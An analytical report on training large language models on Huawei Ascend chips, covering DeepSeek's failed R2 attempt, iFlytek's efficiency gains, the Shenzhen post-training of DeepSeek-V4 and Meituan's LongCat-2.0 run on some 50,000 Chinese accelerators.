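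Weak software can do the most harm. Training code calls on hundreds of operators, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. If an operator is missing, engineers can usually build it from simpler ones, which adds memory traffic, or run it on the host processor, which is even slower. An inaccurate operator is worse because an error too small to notice in one step affects every gradient that passes through it, and the loss may drift from its expected curve after days of apparently normal training. To find the cause, engineers typically run the same data through a trusted system, often an Nvidia one, and compare the results layer by layer until they find where the two diverge.

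Inaccurate arithmetic therefore best fits the phrase "no successful run", because it can ruin a model on a cluster that is otherwise working well. Very frequent stops would also fit, but slow links alone would not, unless DeepSeek counted a run that was too slow as a failure. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei was having "growing pains" with training on Ascend and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time". That view is reasonable if the trouble was mainly in the software, which Huawei can fix without making a new chip.

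### iFlytek: named testimony about the cost of moving

iFlytek is an outside customer of Huawei, as DeepSeek was, but it has described its difficulties under its own name. It also had less choice. The United States put the company on its Entity List in October 2019, which barred it from buying advanced American chips, according to Jiang's *Tech war* in the South China Morning Post.

iFlytek's *2023 年年度报告* (2024), its annual report, describes a joint team of several hundred people from iFlytek and Huawei that improved the operator library and built Feixing-1, which iFlytek calls China's first all-domestic computing platform for AI. The two companies had started this work in May 2023. The record of the April 2025 meeting lists four difficulties: connecting 10,000 chips at high speed, hiding communication behind computation, switching frequently between training and inference, and the operators.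 Two of these correspond to complaints the Financial Times heard about Chinese chips, though iFlytek's list does not include chip failures.

iFlytek's managers put the delay at two to three months behind the best models in the industry, and said that staying on domestic chips had also cost extra computing power. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, gave three months in the statement that Jiang reports. The company hasn't published what the extra computing cost. Caixin Global's *iFlytek to funnel $330 million from fundraiser into leasing domestic AI muscle* (2025) reports that iFlytek set aside 2.4 billion yuan to rent domestic computing power, but that is the price of the capacity and not of the inefficiency.

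*2025年年度暨2026年第一季度业绩说明会* (2026), iFlytek's slides for a results presentation in April 2026, has the most useful figures. It gives the training efficiency of the 910B as a percentage of the A800's, the A800 being Nvidia's version of the A100 for China. For reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning, efficiency rose from 30% in December 2024 to 84% in June 2025. For MoE models, it rose from 30% in March 2025, with the software as delivered, to 93% in October.

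The MoE figure rose in ten steps, none of which added more than 12 percentage points, so there was evidently no single fault to repair. The Pangu team also used several of the techniques, including MC2, selective recomputation, moving data off the chip to save memory, and fused operators.

The two curves start at the same point, although iFlytek had by then worked on the 910B for well over a year. At the April 2025 meeting, it claimed to train its own model at 85% of the A100's efficiency, but its MoE training had started at 30% only a month earlier. Much of the tuning seems to be specific to one type of model or training and has to be redone for the next. A job that takes 100 days on A800s would take about 330 days on the same number of Ascend chips at the initial MoE efficiency, and 108 days at the final efficiency.

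These percentages may be unreliable, because iFlytek does not explain how it measured the A800, and a poorly tuned Nvidia system would make the 910B look better. The company's claims are also inconsistent. In April 2025 it said that training general and reasoning models on the 910B reached between 85% and 95% of the A100's performance, yet its later slides show reinforcement learning two months afterwards at no more than 84% of the A800, which has slower links between chips. Jiang quotes Liu as giving 73%, up from 25% at the end of the previous year. The curves in the slides look more reliable than the round figures because they show gradual steps.

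The comparison is also with an old chip, the A800. iFlytek's own table lists peak 16-bit performance of 312 TFLOPS for the A800, 313 for the 910B and 989 for Nvidia's H200. At equal utilization, 93% of an A800's performance is about 29% of an H200's.

iFlytek has trained Spark X1, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, this way. The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company said the model matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in overall performance. iFlytek told investors that a single training run cost about as much as one of DeepSeek-V3. If so, and if its computing was no cheaper per operation, its runs probably used no more operations than V3's, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the 6*ND* rule. iFlytek doesn't give the number of training tokens, so this estimate can't be checked.

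A year later iFlytek was still cautious about the 910B. Its *2025年年度报告* (2026) states that running a finished model on domestic chips is fairly mature technology, but training one is much harder, particularly with very long contexts and reinforcement learning for agents. By then iFlytek had trained small and medium-sized models on the 910B with DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the preceding text. Its Spark X2-Flash, released in April 2026, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. The company was working with Huawei on the newer Ascend 950 for a large flagship model, which it planned to release in October 2026.

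iFlytek also claims to be the only mainstream Chinese developer that trains entirely on domestic chips. It counts a developer as mainstream if it is in the top ten by app downloads or by share of public tenders, a definition that must leave out Huawei itself.

The company has reasons to stress both the difficulty and the success. It sells its models to state-owned firms as fully domestic, and Liu has asked for special financial support for companies that train on domestic chips, according to China Daily. In the same appeal, Liu called the domestic software ecosystem weak and its training frameworks incomplete. An executive so committed to Ascend is unlikely to have made up these problems, but the request for subsidies gives Liu some reason to emphasize them.

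### Zhipu and the large platforms

The Beijing AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced on 14 January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image on Ascend chips. Zhipu called GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art multimodal model in China to complete training on domestic hardware, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026) also reports that the training ran entirely on Ascend. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How GLM-Image Generates High‑Quality Text‑to‑Image on Huawei Ascend Chips*, lists the stages as data preparation, large-scale pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on Atlas 800T A2 servers with Huawei's MindSpore framework. The Pangu Ultra paper cites specifications for the same type of server, so the chips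 were probably 910Bs.

GLM-Image is good but not the best. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that it scored 95.24% on rendering English text, close to Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 (95.61%) but behind ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 (98.9%). On DPG-Bench, which tests how well an image follows a complicated description, it scored 84.78%, below Seedream 4.5 (88.63%) and Qwen-Image (88.32%).

This is a real success for Ascend because an outside company used its chips for the training, including pre-training. But image generators are usually far smaller than leading language models, so training them takes fewer chips and runs into fewer faults. Zhipu's claim covers only this model, not the language models it is better known for. Zhipu also stood to gain from the publicity, since it had just gone public and Invezz links the rise in its shares to investors' enthusiasm for Chinese AI chips.

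Apart from ByteDance's and Tencent's plans to keep Nvidia chips for training, the evidence on the largest platforms is about which chips they ordered. In August 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others to justify their orders for Nvidia's H20, according to Reuters sources cited by TrendForce. insideHPC describes the H20 as roughly as powerful as China's own chips. If so, the companies wanted it for some reason other than speed, perhaps its software or availability. Many of the orders may have been for inference, so they don't establish how the companies rated Ascend for training.

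| Company and model | Work on Ascend | Who reports it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R2 | Training, stage unknown | Three anonymous people, through the Financial Times | No successful run |
| DeepSeek, R2 | Inference | The same people | Still in preparation in August 2025 |
| iFlytek, Spark models | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | iFlytek | Models released, with delays of two to three months |
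| Zhipu, GLM-Image | Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Zhipu, through Invezz and others | Model released |
| ByteDance and Tencent | Inference | Blablová and Rahman | Planned in 2025 |

### How DeepSeek could fail where Huawei succeeded

Access to Huawei's engineers may partly explain why Huawei succeeded in training on Ascend and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek had a visiting team of Huawei engineers on site, but this was much less support than iFlytek had, with several hundred people over two years and, by its own account, deep access to the inner workings of Huawei's software. Huawei itself employs both the people who find a faulty operator and the people who can rewrite it.

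Time probably mattered more. After solving its networking problems, iFlytek needed another seven months to raise MoE training from 30% to 93% of an A800's performance. Huawei had started with a slow run on its older chips in 2023. According to the anonymous Pangu engineer, it had also failed to train a 230-billion-parameter model before its first published success on the newer chips. DeepSeek had about four months between R1's release and the planned date for R2. If it started near iFlytek's initial performance, it would have reached that date at about the stage when iFlytek was still making improvements. Other outside companies got further with more time, and Meituan later trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

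DeepSeek's difficulty with Ascend more likely came from its training system, which used FP8 arithmetic and DualPipe, than from the design of its model. Huawei chose the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE to suit the 910B and ended up with nearly the same design as DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek's architecture was close to what Huawei considered ideal for its own chip. Replacing a training system is also harder than changing the width of a layer.

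DeepSeek also had an alternative to Ascend. Tom's Hardware repeats reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. For a company with Nvidia chips, a slow and troublesome Ascend run is a waste of time even if it would eventually finish. iFlytek had no such alternative and Huawei had strong commercial reasons to persist, so both may have worked through problems that DeepSeek sensibly chose not to solve.

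Huawei and DeepSeek may have meant different things by success. Huawei needed to prove that its chips could produce a good model, and one about level with R1 was enough. DeepSeek already had R1, so a run that reached the same level several months later would have been useless. Liang's reported dissatisfaction with R2 is consistent with a model that worked but wasn't good enough. This is speculation, but the Financial Times account doesn't rule it out.

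Finally, companies choose what to publish. Huawei wrote papers about the runs that worked, while the story of its failed 230-billion-parameter model comes only from an anonymous person claiming to be a former insider. DeepSeek's failure also reached the public through unnamed sources, and it made headlines because the company was famous. A smaller developer that gave up on Ascend after a month would probably have attracted no attention. Nobody outside Huawei can estimate how often large training runs on Ascend fail, because the total number of attempts is unknown.

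## DeepSeek-V4: its training hardware and a post-training run on Ascend

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model after the failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend. V4 comes in two sizes, both mixture-of-experts models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Flash and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, which is about three times as many as for V3 and slightly fewer than for Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

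The report's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training cover the batch sizes, learning rates and training software, but don't give the type or number of chips that trained the models. They do describe DeepSeek's tests, on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs, of a new way to overlap computation with the traffic between experts. DeepSeek measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, but published only the Nvidia version of the code.

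The description of the training software suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Nvidia GPUs. DeepSeek built the software on the system it had used to train V3 on Nvidia H800s, and kept a modified form of the DualPipe schedule. To make training exactly repeatable, it gave each "SM" its own buffer for adding up attention gradients. An SM, or streaming multiprocessor, is the basic processing block of an Nvidia GPU, and Ascend chips have none. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own and checked new operators against hand-written CUDA code. This is not proof, because a company with two versions of its software might describe only one, but it would be odd to describe the Nvidia version if the model was trained mainly on Ascend.

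### Huawei's part in training V4

On the day of the release, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei also announced that its supernodes with the newer Ascend 950 could run V4, which refers to inference.

Other outlets stretched Huawei's claim. The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reported that Huawei's chips were used for some of V4's training, without limiting this to Flash. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend to train the model, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that V4 avoided Nvidia entirely by training on Ascend. Both reports conflict with The Standard (2026), which reported that DeepSeek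 had not disclosed its training processors, and with Quartz (2026), which noted that the division of work between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown. Huawei had an incentive to claim as much as it could, so its narrower wording is the most credible account of Ascend's role.

"Part of the training" could still mean a stretch of pre-training, or it could mean reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Even if Ascend chips had done all of Flash's pre-training, that would be only a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training compute. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia chips may have done most of the training, which agrees with what an American official had said before the release.

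DeepSeek seems to have kept working on Ascend training after R2. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, who attributes V4's delay partly to moving the training framework from Nvidia to Ascend and partly to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. Zhou also reports a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company was again having to adapt to different chips, according to an insider.

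Hardware may not have caused every failure, because models of this design can evidently become unstable on chips that work correctly. The technical report describes loss spikes during V4's training that returned after DeepSeek rolled the model back to an earlier state. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which token routing seemed to make worse. It stopped the spikes by capping some of those values and, when a spike occurred, by temporarily choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters.

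### The Shenzhen post-training run

A better-documented use of Ascend came from outside DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek had published V4's parameters, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute could continue training the finished model on Ascend 910C supernodes. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), published in July, describes the work. The team used full-parameter training, which can change all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, while less resource-intensive methods adjust only a small set of added parameters.

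The team wanted to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, routing and allocating resources. It collected about 100,000 documents on the subject, added general text, and trained the model to predict the next token in this material (continued pre-training). It then generated 10,000 worked answers, kept 8,881 after cleaning, and trained the model on those (supervised fine-tuning).

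It worked out the method on Flash and then applied it to Pro. On four sets of operations-research problems, with four attempts at each problem, V4-Pro's average score rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 76.7%. Scores on general tests mostly held steady or rose. Badly wrong gradients would have damaged the model, so these results are good evidence that the software for V4-Pro computed correctly.

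The open-source training recipe ran V4-Pro at an MFU of 11.67%, and the team's improvements raised this to 34.22%, a factor of 2.93.

### Raising utilization from 12% to 34%

The team first profiled V4-Pro's training. In one step, communication took up 52% of the chips' recorded working time, slightly more than computation.

| Cause of communication | Seconds | Share of communication |
|---|---|---|
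| Tensor and data parallelism | 19.7 | 48.4% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 15.0 | 36.7% |
| Expert parallelism | 5.9 | 14.5% |

Traffic between experts, the main worry on the 910B, was the smallest of the three. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule that helps explain this. Computation can hide the traffic if a chip's peak speed divided by its network bandwidth is below 6,144, the number of operations V4-Pro performs per byte transferred for each token sent to an expert. A 910B with a peak of 376 TFLOPS and a 25 GB/s link to other servers has a ratio of about 15,000, which is far too high. The supernode's fast network extends across servers, which removes most of the problem.

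The team made improvements on three levels, starting with how it divided the model among chips. Each NPU in its cluster has 64 GB of memory, and the simplest way to fit the model was to split every matrix across four NPUs. The team instead handled the two halves of each layer separately, splitting the attention matrices across only two NPUs to reduce communication and leaving each expert whole. Like Huawei's Pangu team, it chose a pipeline with thin interleaved slices over a variant of DualPipe to save memory, since the NPUs were already using up to 55 GB. The DualPipe variant would also have hidden mainly the traffic between experts, which was not the bottleneck.

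At the second level, the team overlapped computation with waiting and data transfers. Chips have to wait for the token counts before they can send tokens to their experts, so the team had them compute the shared expert, which doesn't depend on the counts, during that wait. The team also kept the optimizer's data in the host servers' memory, as Huawei had done for PanGu-Σ in 2023, but avoided most of the waiting. While the chip updates one block of parameters, it fetches the next block and sends back the previous one.

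The third level was the operators, also called kernels. V4's sparse attention runs badly on Ascend. Its backward pass took more computing time than any other operator, at 17% of the total, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for only about a tenth of that time. The rest was spent finding and moving data. To speed up such operators, the team built AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites an operator, tests the result on a real Ascend chip and keeps the change if the output is still correct and the operator runs at least 2% faster. AuraKernel found that neighbouring tokens attend to almost exactly the same blocks of earlier text, but the original operator fetched those blocks again for each token. Processing several tokens together made the backward pass 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

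The training step also included many tiny operations. One step launched 206,503 operators on the profiled hardware, 40,063 of which only converted numbers from one format to another. The team merged chains of small operations into single ones that keep intermediate results on the chip. Merging the forward pass of the activation function made it almost nine times as fast. The time saved across the seven chains in the paper adds up to 6.7 of the step's 39.8 seconds of computation.

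The MFU of 34.22% is hard to verify, because the paper's account of the training system gives neither the tokens per second nor the peak speed used to calculate it. The profile does allow a rough check of the starting MFU of 11.67%. Matrix multiplication took a third of the computing time, and the multiplying circuits were active for between 53% and 87% of that, depending on the operator. They were therefore active for 22% of all computing time. A quarter of this was recomputation to save memory, which MFU doesn't count, so useful multiplication filled about 16% of the computing time. Waiting for the network lowers MFU further, which makes 11.67% plausible.

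The final figure of 34% is harder to reproduce. The merged operators and the faster attention together save about 8 seconds of computation. If nothing else changed, useful multiplication would then fill about 21% of the computing time, even if the chips never waited for data. Reaching 34% would take a large further gain from the new layout and from less recomputation. Alternatively, the team may have counted generously, for example by using a low figure for the chips' peak performance, as Huawei appears to have done for its Pangu models. The 2.93-fold gain is more reliable than either percentage, provided that the team measured both the same way.

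### What a team without Huawei's help could expect

A team that downloaded the open-source recipe would have started at 11.67%. At that speed, a job that takes ten days on the optimized system would take 29 days, or would need almost three times as many chips to finish in ten. The Pangu team and iFlytek had also started with low figures for their MoE models.

Ascend is probably not the only reason for the low baseline. V4 was only three months old when the paper came out, and its design is unusual. When AMD adapted V4-Flash to its own GPUs, it found that each of the model's main design choices broke an assumption in the standard Megatron training code. A fair comparison would need the MFU of an equally untuned V4 on Nvidia chips, which the Shenzhen team doesn't report.

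Huawei was a partner in the project, and the fine-tuning used scripts from Huawei's MindSpeed software. Like iFlytek's experience, the result therefore shows what an outside institute can achieve together with Huawei.

The team plans to release its optimized operators, which would give later users a better starting point, at least for V4. AuraKernel may matter more in the long run, because rewriting Ascend operators has so far required specialists, most of whom presumably work at Huawei. But the agent needs a working operator to start from and a reliable test of correctness, so it can't replace the engineers who first get a new model running.

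### The June announcement and the size of the cluster

The Shenzhen government announced the project on 5 June, seven weeks before the paper. Feng, citing the government's post, reports that the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips. 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) adds that MFU exceeded 30% and that key operators had become 14% more efficient. Both figures are compatible with the paper, since the team had several more weeks to improve the system and gains vary widely between operators.

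Accounts differ on who led the work. James calls the team Huawei-led. 金融界 names the institute's team first and lists Huawei as one of its partners, along with the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. The paper's title page carries only the institute's name. Huawei's role matters because the announcement presents the work as a third party's achievement.

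The cluster sizes in the paper and the announcement also seem to differ. The only cluster size the paper gives is 128 NPUs in eight nodes, but that cluster trained V4-Flash. Each NPU has 64 GB of memory, half that of a packaged 910C, so the team evidently counts each die as an NPU, and the 128 NPUs are 64 packages.

For V4-Pro, the profile offers a clue. In one step, the trace records 224 backward passes of attention, 96 of them in layers with the kind of attention that selects individual blocks of text. These numbers fit a pipeline stage with seven layers, three of them of that kind, and 32 microbatches. The batch had 1,024 sequences, so the cluster would have processed 32 at a time. With one sequence per copy of the model, that makes 32 copies. Each copy had eight pipeline stages, and the simple layout used four-way tensor parallelism, so the total is

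32 × 8 × 4 = 1,024 NPUs.

This estimate agrees well with "at least 1,000 chips" if the government was also counting dies. The cluster would then have had about 512 packaged 910Cs, half as many as the announcement suggests. The estimate assumes that the trace covers a single NPU, which the paper doesn't confirm. Two-way tensor parallelism would halve the estimate.

### Post-training as evidence about pre-training

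The paper presents one run as its evidence of long-term stability. The team fine-tuned V4-Flash for 800 steps, and no step failed or produced invalid numbers. Each step used 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run used at most 0.84 billion tokens.

| Training of V4-Flash | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's pre-training | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on Ascend, 800 steps | at most 0.84 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ |

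Pre-training took about 38,000 times as much computation as the stability test. If the 128 NPUs ran at 12% to 34% of their peak, as they did on V4-Pro, the test lasted between one and just over three hours. At the failure rate of Reflection's Nvidia cluster, a fault would stop 64 packaged chips about once every three weeks, so finishing this run without one doesn't indicate unusual reliability.

The paper does not say how many steps the V4-Pro runs took, but they would be short even under the generous assumption of 1,500 steps with full batches of 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Such a run would have processed 12.6 billion tokens, or 0.04% of V4-Pro's pre-training data, and taken about eight hours on 1,024 NPUs at 34% utilization. A cluster of that size could easily run for eight hours without a fault.

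Fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters in smaller steps than pre-training does. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, peaked at 0.000005 in the Shenzhen team's fine-tuning of Flash and at 0.000001 in its continued pre-training. DeepSeek originally pre-trained Flash with a peak of 0.00027, which is 54 times the first figure and 270 times the second. These ratios are approximate because the optimizers differ, but a model that starts from trained parameters and changes this slowly is unlikely to develop the loss spikes that DeepSeek had to suppress.

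The evidence on speed applies better to pre-training. Fine-tuning and pre-training use the same forward and backward passes, and the Shenzhen team got them working for a model more than twice the size of Pangu Ultra MoE. If the 34% is right and the peak is 376 TFLOPS per NPU, 1,024 NPUs would need about 850 days to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training. Doing it in three months would take around 9,700 NPUs, or 13 supernodes, before allowing for failures.

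## LongCat-2.0: a model trained on 50,000 Chinese accelerators

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The company says it pre-trained the model, which is the size of V4-Pro, from scratch on Chinese chips in somewhat over a month. According to The Standard, Meituan claims to be the first to train and run a trillion-parameter model entirely on a 50,000-chip cluster of Chinese-made processors.

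Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card gives 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The number of active parameters varies because some of the model's experts do nothing and return the token unchanged. A token that goes to several of these zero-computation experts needs less arithmetic. The range is 33 to 56 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, which relays Meituan's launch statement in Chinese. For training compute, only the average matters:

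6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Chinese statement gives a training data size of "over 30T" tokens, which would make the estimated training compute 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both token counts are minimums, so they don't contradict each other.

*Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) and *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (Trivium China, 2026) both call LongCat-2.0 the largest model trained on Chinese chips. It is the largest by parameter count, but its training compute is about level with that of Pangu Ultra, which Huawei described 14 months earlier. About 135 billion of the extra parameters also took very little compute to train, because they form a lookup table for sequences of up to five tokens, which takes up memory but needs almost no arithmetic.

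### Which chip Meituan used

Meituan calls its chips AI ASICs (chips built specifically for AI) and doesn't name their maker. The Chinese launch statement calls the chips Chinese, but Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, found that the English launch post does not. The wording in the two languages differs elsewhere too. The Standard quotes Meituan on its ability to train large models on "domestic computing clusters", while a very similar sentence in the English model card has "alternative hardware platforms".

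The best evidence that the chips are Huawei's comes from the software. According to the Chinese statement, part of the cluster's reliability comes from better handling of errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* also reports that Meituan used the library. HCCL is part of CANN, and a developer with another Chinese maker's chips would have little use for it. The chips are therefore nearly certain to be Ascends, but this evidence doesn't show which generation they are.

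Nugraha quotes Meituan as saying its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)". The 910B has 64 GB, and so does each of the two dies in a 910C. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, lists 64 GB per die among the clues that led outsiders to conclude the chip was the 910C, but that figure fits the 910B equally well. A whole 910C package has 128 GB, so if Meituan used the 910C, it must be counting each die as an accelerator. Its 50,000 accelerators would then be 25,000 packages, or about 65 supernodes.

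Network speed is the weakest clue. xyzlabs mentions links of 200 gigabits per second, but Huawei's 910B cluster for Pangu Ultra had the same speed between servers, and such links are common on other makers' hardware. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarizes the launch post, lists the 200-gigabit cards as part of the system that runs the finished model, and that system may not use the same hardware as the training cluster.

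The size of Meituan's superpods is better evidence that the accelerators are 910Cs rather than 910Bs. Each superpod contains up to 48 machines with a fast internal network, and traffic between superpods goes over RoCE. Huawei's 910C supernode also has 48 nodes and the same network arrangement, whereas its 910B cluster had fast links only inside each eight-chip server.

Not everyone concluded that Meituan used the 910C. TechRadar quotes the analyst TP Huang, who took the release as proof of what Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD can do. That system uses the newer Ascend 950, which doesn't match Meituan's description because Huawei lists it with over 100 GB of memory. The timing also makes the Ascend 950 unlikely, since Meituan already had a preview of the model open for testing on 24 April, according to GMT8 Press (2026).

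xyzlabs notes that neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed the chip, and Tabbit was still calling the 910C an inference on 20 September. It is a good inference, though, and the rest of this section's calculations assume it.

The number of chips is also somewhat imprecise. The launch post gives "over 50K", while GMT8 Press cites industry sources for 50,000 to 60,000. Nugraha notes that the post also mentions tens of thousands of superpods, which is impossible with 50,000 chips. Meituan probably meant tens of thousands of accelerators grouped into superpods.

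### Speed and utilization

Meituan doesn't publish an MFU, but the Chinese statement gives a throughput of over a trillion tokens a day in steady running. That is 11.6 million tokens per second, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second by the usual count of six per active parameter. What this implies for utilization depends on what Meituan counts as a chip:

| Cluster | Useful TFLOPS per chip | Peak TFLOPS per chip | MFU |
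|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 dies | 67 | 376 | 18% |
| 60,000 dies | 56 | 376 | 15% |
| 50,000 packages | 67 | 752 | 9% |

Because of the memory figure, the first two rows are much more likely than the third. The calculation leaves out attention, and including it would raise the percentages somewhat.

LongCat-2.0's MFU was 18%, compared with 15% for Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE when calculated the same way (Huawei reported 30%). Each of Meituan's dies did about 20% more useful arithmetic than each of Huawei's chips in that run, but a little less than Huawei's chips did after another month of tuning, when Huawei claimed an MFU of 41%. Meituan therefore seems to have lost little or no performance per chip by using a far larger cluster, although it had the advantage of the supernode's network, which was faster than that of Huawei's 910B cluster.

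xyzlabs gives a much higher MFU of over 30%, together with a 14% improvement in key operators. On 50,000 dies, 30% would mean about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, and a company that had reached 1.7 trillion would hardly have advertised "over 1T". The Shenzhen government had announced the same two figures, over 30% and 14%, for the post-training of DeepSeek-V4 a few weeks earlier. Most likely somebody mixed up the two projects.

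Meituan's figures for its improvements don't quite agree either. In its launch post, Meituan reports a gain of over 35% in training throughput compared with a naive implementation, while in its Chinese statement it reports that MFU rose by a factor of 1.5. Throughput and MFU rise in proportion for the same model on the same chips, so the two figures must use different baselines.

Most of the techniques behind these gains were also used in the other Ascend runs. According to Tabbit, using the superpods' fast network raised throughput by about 30%. Meituan also used selective recomputation and split the optimizer's data among the copies of the model. When a chip ran out of memory, the system automatically moved data elsewhere instead of crashing. TechRadar reports that memory was the main constraint. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model of this size and its optimizer data take up 22 TB, the full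 memory of 350 dies. But Meituan used the Muon optimizer, which needs less memory than the usual one.

LongCat's large lookup table doesn't fit any of the standard ways of dividing a model, so Meituan added another form of parallelism just for the table. The model's layers also have an unusual layout, in which a dense block runs alongside the experts instead of before or after them, so the chips work on the dense block while tokens travel to their experts. The Pangu team had to interleave two microbatches to get the same overlap. Meituan introduced this layout in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier model with 560 billion parameters, trained on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days.

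In the training phase that used million-token sequences, Meituan split individual sequences across more than 512 chips, according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips*. The phase covered hundreds of billions of tokens, one or two per cent of all training tokens.

### Faults and wrong answers

At the failure rate of Reflection's Nvidia cluster, a 35-day run on 50,000 chips would stop about 1,350 times, or half as many if the two dies of a 910C fail as one unit.

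The time lost this way depends mainly on how fast the cluster restarts. If it saves its progress every ten minutes, the 35 days of work would take 52 to 72 days with half-hour restarts, as on Reflection's cluster, and 40 to 45 days with five-minute restarts. Tabbit's summary puts the actual run at more than a month, and Nugraha quotes the model card as giving "millions of accelerator-days" (an earlier version had "accelerator-hours"). On 50,000 accelerators, two million accelerator-days is 40 days. These descriptions are vague, but they suggest that Meituan either restarted much faster than Reflection did or had fewer faults per chip.

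The Chinese statement describes the methods only briefly. The system detects faults and recovers from them automatically, and it can add or remove chips during training, which presumably lets the run continue with fewer chips while engineers repair the rest. When a network link fails, traffic moves to another, and the repaired link must pass a stress test before it rejoins. Meituan says these measures cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after, so the number of remaining failures is unknown.

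A faulty chip can return a wrong number and keep running, which is harder to notice than a chip that stops. To catch such errors, Meituan made its training deterministic, so that repeating a step on the same data gives the same result down to the last bit. Any difference between two runs of a step means something is broken.

Training isn't normally repeatable in this way. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Chips working in parallel add their results in whatever order they arrive, and enforcing a fixed order can be very slow. According to BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, deterministic versions of some operators on domestic chips were at first 20 to 70 times slower than ordinary ones, until Meituan rewrote the backward pass of attention and reduced its slowdown to about 5%. BestHub attributes these details to a technical report, but as of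 early August Nugraha could find only a launch post for LongCat-2.0. The details may therefore describe LongCat-Flash, for which Meituan had already used deterministic computation to detect silent errors.

Meituan also changed how the chips add up long lists of numbers, using a tree of partial sums to reduce rounding error. BF16, for example, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a chip that adds 1,024 ones one after another gets stuck at 256. If it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 1,024. Chips usually hold such sums at higher precision, where the error is far smaller, but a small error repeated in every gradient for a month can still do damage. An inaccurate operator is one of the likelier explanations for DeepSeek's failed run in 2025.

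The model card reports "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes", which does not rule out spikes from which the model recovered without help. "Rollbacks" here must mean deliberate returns to an earlier checkpoint because training had gone wrong, not ordinary restarts after hardware faults. Even so, this is a better record than DeepSeek's with V4, where loss spikes recurred after DeepSeek rolled the model back.

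Meituan hasn't published the loss curve, the number of restarts, the share of time lost or the dates of the run, so it is hard to assess how reliably the training ran.

### A larger cluster, but not a larger run

Meituan used about the same amount of compute as Huawei had for Pangu Ultra, but with six times as many chips it needed perhaps half the time or less. Larger training runs depend on larger clusters, because a developer can't make up for a small cluster by training for years. If Meituan's throughput figure is right, faults and slow links don't make Ascend clusters impractical, at least up to 50,000 chips. It was reasonable to suspect that they would, since the Ascend runs published before this release had used no more than about 10,000.

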